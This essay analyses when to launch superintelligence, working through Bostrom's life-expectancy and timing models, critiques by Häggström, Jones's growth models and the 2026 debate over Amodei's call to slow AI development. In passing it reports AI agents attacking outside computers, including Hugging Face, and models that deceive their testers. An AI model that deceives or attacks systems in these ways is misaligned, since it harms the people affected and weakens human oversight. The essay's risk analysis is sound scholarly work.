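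### The life-expectancy limit

People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom gets this by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73. He assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying is about 0.07% a year. If that chance never rose with age, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

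Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching now gives a life expectancy of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The general condition also allows for a change in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m₁ is the chance after a successful launch. Someone with a constant yearly chance m of dying lives 1/m more years on average, so m₀ is 1/40 for 40 more years and m₁ is 1/1,400 for 1,400 more years. The value of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. Never launching is worth q₀/m₀ and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁, so the condition holds when launching is worth more.

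| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The second row is for superintelligence that adds only 20 years, perhaps because it cures many diseases but not ageing. The limit is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%, still well above most published estimates of extinction risk.

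The average hides a conflict between old and young. If superintelligence adds 20 years to everyone's life, a woman with five years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, while a child with 70 years left should accept only 22%. They agree only if the gain is enormous. If superintelligence gives everyone 1,400 years, both limits are at least 95%.

These limits apply only to the death of everyone, so someone whose p(doom) includes AI takeovers that leave people alive should exclude those before comparing. Bostrom points out that the tolerable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence could therefore be even higher than 97%. But the model also includes no outcome worse than death. Several online commenters on the paper thought that getting alignment nearly right would likely lead to permanent servitude, under an AI or whoever controls it. Anyone who agrees should accept less risk than the model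 allows.

### When to launch

In practice, people can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom supposes that the risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction each year, and that people keep dying at the rate m₀ until the launch. The delay that gives the highest life expectancy is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

The rate r measures how fast safety work reduces the risk, and is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch immediately. Another way to put the rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). With 10% progress a year, that is 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% reaches this level in about eight months, and one that starts at 50% takes a little over nine years. These are some of the delays that Bostrom lists:

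| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

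Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it hardly improves, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

### Discounting, quality and diminishing value

People may value a year of life in the distant future less than next year. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3%, which makes a year of life a century from now worth about a twentieth of a year today. The 1,400-year life is then worth about 33 present years and the 40-year life about 18. In a choice between launching now and never launching, this lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%.

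He then supposes that life after the launch would be twice as good, which makes early launches more attractive again. But even if life afterwards were infinitely good, someone with a 3% discount rate who expected the risk to fall by 10% a year should wait whenever the risk was above about 34%, because waiting would improve her chance of surviving to enjoy it.

Finally, he accounts for the fact that people probably value a tenth century of life less than a first. He uses a typical curve from health economics, on which doubling the length of a life makes it about 67% more valuable. The next table adds these changes one at a time, with safety improving by 10% a year. The delays are Bostrom's, and the now-or-never limits follow from his assumptions.

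| Assumptions | Now-or-never limit | Delay if risk is 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life count equally | 97% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount added | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good added | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing value added | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The delays change less than the limits do, but launching after a modest delay can still be very dangerous. Under the assumptions in the last row, someone who starts from a 50% risk should launch after 8.4 years, when the AI would still have a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

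The curve for diminishing value also implies an unusually high tolerance for risk. Bostrom introduces it by observing that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Someone with this curve would refuse that bet, but, ignoring discounting, would accept it if winning multiplied her remaining life by slightly more than 2.5. If she had 40 years left, she would accept a coin flip between living about 102 more years and dying immediately, which many people would surely refuse.

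### Priority to the worse off

Some philosophers and economists think society should give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours launching sooner, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose if the launch goes wrong, and many of them can't wait ten years for a safer one.

One objection is that a person who reaches 70 has had a full life, so the people with most at stake are the young, who might be killed before they reach that age. Bostrom accepts that this view would justify much longer delays, but he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but not that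 they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to go best once researchers have the finished system, because they can test it directly and use it to help with the work. He therefore splits the wait into the time before anyone can build such a system and a deliberate pause before its full release. In his illustrations, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The risk roughly halves over the first 1.3 years.

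Suppose that capable systems are five years away, and that the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year until they arrive. The best pause is then 9.4 months. It would be 1.3 years if the risk started at 50%, and 2.2 years if it started at 80%. Bostrom also considers a world that could speed up the first stage. With a starting risk of 20%, the best plan would be to build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch would come about four and a half years earlier, and the risk at launch would rise only from about 9.4% to 10.5%.

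He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version of the model, nobody knows how risky the system is, but tests provide some evidence. The best plan is to launch quickly if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

The strategy depends on figures that Bostrom chose for illustration, and on the finished system staying harmless until its release. If a much more capable system attacked outside computers during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the catastrophe could come during the pause. A pause could also be hard to sustain. Bostrom prefers one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, since that kind of pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he says any lead today amounts to a few months, which is too short for some of the pauses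 he favours.

Longer pauses would need government involvement, and he lists many ways such pauses could go wrong. For example, work could move to less careful countries or into military programmes, or computing power could build up during the pause and make progress more explosive afterwards. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### A rough check using daily deaths

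A rough estimate of the deaths during a delay doesn't require Bostrom's model. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the 8.3 billion alive. If a successful launch would end death altogether, a year's delay saves lives on balance when it cuts the risk of killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

The exact figure is slightly lower, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died anyway in a failed launch:

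fall in risk > 0.75% × (1 − risk after the delay)

If the risk after the delay is 10%, each year of delay must reduce the risk by 0.68 percentage points to break even. If the risk after the delay is 50%, the break-even reduction is 0.38 points. Both figures halve if superintelligence could save only half of the people who would otherwise die. If it could save all of them, cutting the risk from 10% to 5% would justify a delay of about seven years.

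This check reveals a problem with the timing tables. Bostrom gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, more than three times the real death rate. Both rates are compatible with an average of 40 years left, because most people alive today are fairly young and won't die for decades. But in the model, 22% of people alive today die within ten years, when the true share is under a tenth, so the model exaggerates the harm of a short delay.

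If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a delay of eight months with an annual death rate of 2.5%, and about 11 years with a rate of 0.75%. The right answer is somewhat less than 11 years, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Still, even someone who accepts Bostrom's ethics and his figure of 1,400 years should often wait much longer than his tables suggest.

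The proposal to rush and then pause passes the check, because launching four and a half years earlier would save about 3% of humanity and add about one percentage point of risk. But this depends on the rapid progress at the start of the pause. If the risk fell by only 5% a year throughout, the earlier launch would add nearly four percentage points of risk and save less than 3% of humanity, so it would cause more deaths than it prevented.

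### People not yet born

Bostrom says that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, which he defers to later work. In a note at the top of the forum version, he adds that this later work "might never get done".

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this infuriating. He thinks it lets Bostrom argue for rushing ahead and then, if anyone objects, say that he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Some readers did take the paper as a recommendation. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), the online campaigner for faster AI known as Beff Jezos praised Bostrom for endorsing acceleration.

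Bostrom has answered similar complaints online. He said that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is right all things considered, but that it may be part of a better view, and that philosophers often study one part at a time. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on living citizens than on people who might exist in future millennia. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive does well.

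The critic is right, and even a little concern for future generations changes the answer. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's basic model is after about nine years, when the risk is 32% and life expectancy is 774 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for future generations could wait about 22 years, when the risk would be 16%.

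The disagreement also matters for who makes the decision. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concluded that selfish people who value their own survival should accept greater risks than would be rational for humanity.

### What people would accept

Häggström also doubts that most people want what Bostrom assumes they want. If someone asked an average person what chance of everyone dying in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, he expects they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. This is only his guess, since he cites no survey.

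A person who values the longer life at V times her ordinary remaining life should accept a risk of up to 1 − 1/V. If she counts every year equally, V is 35 (1,400 years divided by 40) and the limit is 97%. If she thinks the longer life would be only 10% better, V is 1.1 and the limit is 9%. The argument therefore depends on how much people value very long lives, and Bostrom's evidence on this comes from studies of lives of ordinary length.

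People also care about each other. Bostrom accepts that a grandmother might want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but he thinks this roughly cancels out, because young people would want to hurry for the sake of their parents and grandparents. It may not cancel out, because many people can accept that their parents will die of old age but would do almost anything to stop their children dying young. Bostrom could reply that they accept deaths from old age only because nobody has been able to prevent them.

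Critics of the paper often mention the 95% figure, but in the basic model, an immediate launch at a 95% risk makes sense only if safety work makes no progress. If the risk falls by even 0.1% a year, it is better to wait about 17 years.

### Consent

The heart patient accepts the risk of surgery for herself, but launching superintelligence would impose a risk on everyone, including healthy people who would refuse it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, but Häggström writes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

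Häggström admits that medical consent doesn't transfer easily to projects that affect everyone. Giving each person a veto would block every large project, but without a veto, some people would face risks they never agreed to. He therefore argues for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and calls Bostrom's silence on consent elitist.

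Consent can also be an objection to delaying AI. A man dying of cancer hasn't consented to a ban on the technology that might cure him, and a healthy majority could outvote him. But while a patient may choose a dangerous operation for himself, no hospital would perform one that had a 10% chance of killing everyone else in the building. Consent is therefore a stronger objection to launching AI than to delaying it, at least while the delay is temporary.

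Asking for consent once may not be enough either. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying that figure to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of extinction would pass 50% by the 35th.

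### Who survives and who benefits

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader pointed out that a machine certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years would then produce about the same life expectancy as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Nearly everyone would find such a machine monstrous. Yet for anyone who cares about future people, it is better than the gamble, because the survivors could have descendants.

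Bostrom replied that he meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at risks up to 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. He also said that the machine would leave people with extremely unequal lives, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

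The first reply is fair, and his later models do lower the limit. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is weaker, because the developer who launches the system acts knowing it may kill people. The point about equality has merit, but equality would be a strange reason to prefer a gamble that usually kills everyone.

The life-expectancy figure is an average, so it hides the same problem among survivors. Suppose a successful launch gives 1,400 years to only 1% of people, perhaps the richest, and leaves everyone else with their usual 40. Average life expectancy would be 53.6 years, and the limit on risk would still be 25%. At that limit, 99% of people would face a one in four chance of death and gain nothing.

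### Whether medicine needs superintelligence

Researchers might also slow ageing without superintelligence, by ordinary means or with less capable AI systems that are easier to control. Bostrom accepts that this would justify much longer delays. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence. Most people now alive could expect to live to see it, and researchers would have five more decades to make it safe.

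He also models death rates falling suddenly to the level he hopes superintelligence would bring. If capable systems are five years away and the starting risk is 80%, the best pause lengthens from 2.2 years to 7.4. With a lower discount rate of 1.5%, it lengthens to 22.2 years.

Critics complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. A small chance hardly affects his now-or-never limit. If there is a 10% chance that medicine will give people 1,400 years anyway, life expectancy without superintelligence is 176 years, and the limit falls from 97% to 87%. If the chance is 50%, the limit is 49%. The chance of a breakthrough matters more when deciding when to launch, because anyone who expects a treatment within her lifetime loses much less by waiting.

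Some critics suggested preserving people's brains after death in the hope that later technology could revive them, which would also reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve enough for revival, but hardly anyone signs up. He is more hopeful about longevity medicine, which he says AI short of superintelligence might speed up. He takes this as another reason to start any pause as late as possible. It is also a reason to doubt that his heart patient is in the predicament he describes, since she may be able to get much of the benefit from a safer treatment.

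## Using the two estimates to decide

Even if a government knew the exact risks of building advanced AI and of not building it, it would still need to know how much each policy would change those risks. If the risk from AI is 50% and nothing can alter it, spending money to reduce it achieves nothing. But if the risk is 2% and a testing law would halve it, the law lowers the risk by one percentage point, which would save 83 million lives on average in a world of 8.3 billion people.

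The size of the risk still limits how much a policy can reduce it. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study put the risk at 0.12%, so by their estimate even a perfect policy would lower it by only 0.12 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk at 20%, a policy that removes less than a hundredth of it would achieve the same reduction.

Gowers applies this reasoning to the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman announced soon after winning a Fields Medal in 2026. Gowers has joined its advisory panel. He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, because reducing a 10% risk by a thousandth would save only about 830,000 lives in expectation.

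Gowers claims only that this would be worth doing, not that mathematicians can do it. To support the 0.1%, he would need a chain of estimates. Suppose, for example, that there is a 5% chance that the institute proves something useful in time, a 40% chance that the leading companies then use it, a 50% chance that nobody else would have found it, and a 10% chance that it prevents extinction. Those multiply to 0.1%. Halving all four still leaves about 520,000 expected lives saved, a great deal for a small institute. The inputs are guesses, as a p(doom) is, but within a few years anyone could check whether the institute had proved anything and whether the companies were using it.

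### When to stop waiting

For a delay, the change is fairly easy to write down. Binder's 2021 model, which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarises in a footnote, weighs the safety that humanity gains by waiting against the background risk it runs in the meantime. Let S be the chance that a launch of superintelligence goes safely and h the yearly hazard of waiting. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as:

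(yearly gain in S) / S > h

Suppose the AI risk is 20% and safety work cuts it by a twentieth each year. After one year the risk is 19%, so the chance of a safe launch has risen from 80% to 81%, a proportional gain of 1.25%. Ord's estimates for existential risks other than AI add up to about 9% a century, or 0.09% a year. The gain from waiting a year is much larger than the risk from those other causes, so humanity should wait.

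If the risk p falls at a rate r, the yearly gain in S is r × p, which shrinks as p falls. The two sides balance when p = h/(h + r), which is about 1.7% here. The risk takes about 48 years to fall to that level.

| Years of waiting | AI risk at launch | Humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 12% | 87% |
| 20 | 7.2% | 91% |
| 48 | 1.7% | 94% |
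| 100 | 0.1% | 91% |

Most of the benefit comes in the first twenty years, and waiting a century is no better than waiting twenty.

By the forty-eighth year, about half of the people now alive will have died. Someone who counts only the survival of people now alive should use those people's death rate as h. At 2.5% a year, the rate in Bostrom's 2026 tables, h is twice the 1.25% gain, so launching immediately is best. At 0.75%, which is closer to the present death rate, the best wait is about nine years.

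All three answers assume that the risk starts at 20% and falls at the same rate. One person says 48 years and another says now because they disagree about whose survival counts.

When a single government or company decides for everyone, the rule can also turn most of a safety improvement into an earlier launch instead of a safer one. Suppose a government fears a 1% chance each year that a rival will destroy it. With the same safety progress, it would wait four years for the AI risk to fall from 20% to about 16%, then launch. If researchers publish a technique that cuts the risk from 20% to 15% overnight, the government launches immediately. The launch comes four years earlier but is only about one point safer than it would have been, even though the technique removed five points of risk.

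### How much a long future counts

The case for waiting decades depends on caring about people who don't exist yet. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many there could be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ could live there at once, so every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

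Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses at most 1% of a future that lasts a billion years or more, while extinction loses all of it. By his reasoning, reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

He counted only the value lost to delay. Waiting also exposes humanity to background risk. At a background risk of 0.09% a year, a one-percentage-point reduction in AI risk is worth a delay of about a decade. Very long delays make sense only if people can first make the world much safer without superintelligence.

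Bostrom recognized in 2003 that his conclusion wouldn't hold for someone who cares only about existing people. He wrote that such a person has to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive. His 2026 paper quantifies that tradeoff.

### Growth as the prize

Advanced AI might also make people very rich. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what risk of extinction that would justify.

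In Jones's first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries some chance of ending the world. The average American values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 they consume in a year. If the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss from one more year of AI is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so it's worth using. At 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and people shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

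As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying. At a yearly risk of 1%, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists write as γ:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1

Here u is well-being, c is consumption, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being can never exceed ū.

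With γ at 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, raising consumption 55-fold at a one in three risk of extinction. With γ at 2, they should use it for only four and a half years, raising consumption by 57% at a 4% risk of extinction.

The same model implies that poorer people should accept more risk. When γ is 2, the highest acceptable risk is 1.7% a year for the average American and 4% a year for someone who consumes half as much.

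Jones then considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or succeeds. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. "Longer lives" means AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

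If γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more wealth. Longer lives can justify a larger risk because they add years of life, which is also what extinction takes away.

When Jones gives future generations more weight, with γ at 2, the limit for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without longer lives, but rises from 30% to 91% with them. In the second case, caring more about the future favours the gamble, which seems to be the reverse of *Astronomical Waste*. This is because every later generation would live longer too, and because Jones's planner must choose between using AI now and never using it. Almost all of those generations would still benefit if the same medicine arrived fifty years later at a lower risk, so the 91% is a reason not to give up on AI forever but gives little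 reason to hurry.

Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024), in a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, added pauses to the model. A year later, Houlden reported a coding error in the table of best pauses. With the corrected code, some pause is worthwhile in cases where the original table had none.

### Deciding without a figure anyone trusts

Nobody can properly support the p(doom) used in these rules, but a decision often doesn't need an exact value. It may be enough to find the value at which the choice changes and ask whether the true risk could plausibly fall on either side of it.

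The next table gives the lowest AI risk at which a two-year delay is worthwhile under the timing rule. The middle column is based on humanity's survival, with a background risk of 0.09% a year. The last column is based only on the lives of people now alive, with a death rate of 0.75% a year and the assumption that a safe launch would save them all.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Counting humanity's survival | Counting only people now alive |
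|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 43% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 13% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 7.4% |
| 30% | 0.35% | 2.9% |

If safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year, people who care about humanity's survival can favour the delay without settling whether p(doom) is 5%, 10% or 40%. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is below every limit in the table, so it doesn't favour the delay.

The speed of safety progress matters at least as much as the starting risk. For someone who counts only people now alive, the limit is 7.4% if the risk falls by 10% a year and 43% if it falls by 1%. Forecasters have put far more effort into estimating the risk than into estimating how quickly people can reduce it.

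Better evidence is valuable when it could change the decision. Suppose a government thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.12% or 20%. It can launch now, or wait 20 years while the risk falls by 5% a year. Launching gives humanity an 89.9% chance of survival and waiting gives 94.7%, so it should wait. If a study could first reveal which figure was right, the government would launch if the risk was 0.12% and wait if it was 20%. This would raise the chance of survival to about 95.5%, saving roughly 70 million more lives in expectation than waiting without the study.

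Real evidence is much weaker. In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, participants expected the answer to even a top question to narrow the gap between the two camps by only about one percentage point. That might move the sceptics from 0.12% to 1.1%, or the worried group from 20% to 19%. With 5% yearly progress, neither camp would change its mind about a two-year delay.

Another approach is to look for policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates. Placing independent inspectors inside AI companies comes close. Even if the risk of extinction is only 0.12%, inspectors can catch failures like July's attack on Hugging Face. They are nowhere near enough if the risk is 20%, but they would let governments check whether companies were keeping to a slowdown, which makes a stronger policy possible later. A permanent ban is harder to defend in this way, because if the risk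 is tiny, people will have given up the medicine and economic growth AI could have brought for almost no gain in safety.

### Whether this is Pascal's wager

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to multiplying an uncertain probability by an enormous loss. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however unlikely God is, because the reward for belief is infinite. Similarly, if extinction destroys an almost unlimited future, even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. They add that even counting only people alive today, a 1% risk to billions of lives could justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, which they think would be very unwise on so little evidence.

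The comparison fits *Astronomical Waste* quite well. With 10²³ lives at stake, cutting the risk by one part in a trillion would be worth a hundred billion lives, and a government that reasoned like this would never spend money on anything but reducing the risk. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley accept that the argument from the long-term future goes too far for a democracy, because governments that followed it would reduce existential risk even if this required extreme sacrifices from people now alive. They argue that governments don't need it, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

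Most estimates in this debate are also far above the probabilities that make Pascal's wager absurd. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying this year, and nobody thinks she is fanatical for wearing a seat belt. A risk of several percent is dozens of times larger.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the value policymakers ordinarily place on a life to the risk from AI. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of output a year. During the Covid pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a death risk of about 0.3%. In most of the cases he models, Jones finds that spending at least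 1% of output a year is worthwhile, even when he places no value on future generations.

The 5% figure depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. If the spending only cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%, the reduction would be worth $10,000 per person instead of $100,000.

Part of the objection still holds. The estimates of several percent may be wrong, and who has to defend them is a separate question. An old reply to Pascal's wager is that some other god might punish people for believing. Similarly, a law meant to make AI safer could push the work towards less careful developers and increase the risk. When nobody knows whether a policy would raise or lower the risk, the number of lives at stake is not a reason to adopt it.

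### "An extra year or two"

Four days after Coxon resigned, his former chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which calls on the industry to slow down. Amodei's reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could have caused catastrophic damage. He thinks "an extra year or two" spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't want companies to stop training models.

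This claim is about how much a policy would change the risk, so no p(doom) can confirm or refute it. Amodei's follow-up that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds, and says the right choices can make the risks very small.

He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He compares research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers have something to work on. Besides alignment, he would use the time for more careful operations, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

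Supporters have to show that their measures would gain that much time. In November Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay it by an estimated four weeks or so if the company kept it up. Lifland stresses that both numbers are very uncertain. Even so, a delay of a year or two would probably require much longer waits, or other limits as well.

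They also have to show that the time would make AI safer. If "greatly reduce" means that two years would halve the risk, the risk falls by about 29% a year, which is close to the last row of the table for a two-year delay. Almost everyone except the sceptics should then support the slowdown, but many of them shouldn't if the risk falls by only 1% a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good operations and moderate caution will be enough. A useful test would be whether recent safety work has made new models less likely to deceive their testers than older models of similar ability.

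Amodei knows the harm delay can do, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 125 million people will die in the next two years. Even if superintelligence could save all of them, a two-year delay would save lives on balance if it reduced the risk from 20% to below 18.8%. Halving the risk would bring it to 10%, well below that threshold.

Opponents of a slowdown therefore need a better argument than that people would die during the delay. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Suppose that a two-year slowdown would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, but that a less careful developer might use the time to launch first, with a 40% risk. The slowdown then makes extinction more likely only if the chance of being overtaken is above one in three.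 Anyone who thinks that Chinese dominance would itself be a catastrophe should accept only a lower chance of being overtaken. Amodei shares the worry and wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, opposes the plan for a different reason. He doesn't expect AI to cause extinction even if nobody slows down, and he objects to letting two American companies decide who may use a powerful technology. He prefers models that anyone can download, which he thinks would slow AI development automatically, partly because the biggest companies could no longer run their systems at such a loss. If the extinction risk is negligible, the table supports rejecting a delay. If it isn't, he would have to show that open models make a catastrophe less likely, even though nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release.

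Lifland thinks a year or two is far too short. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, and to resume only if the talks fail. The timing rule partly supports him, even with optimistic assumptions about safety research. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every two years, the best wait is about six and a half years for people who count only those now alive, and about twelve and a half for people who count humanity's survival. After two years the risk would still be 10%, and one more year would cut it by almost three percentage points.

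So Amodei needs a reason to limit the slowdown to two years. He says halting development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. In that case, the slowdown can last only as long as the American lead. Lifland says the lead is far shorter than the many years he thinks safety requires, so he considers an agreement with China necessary.
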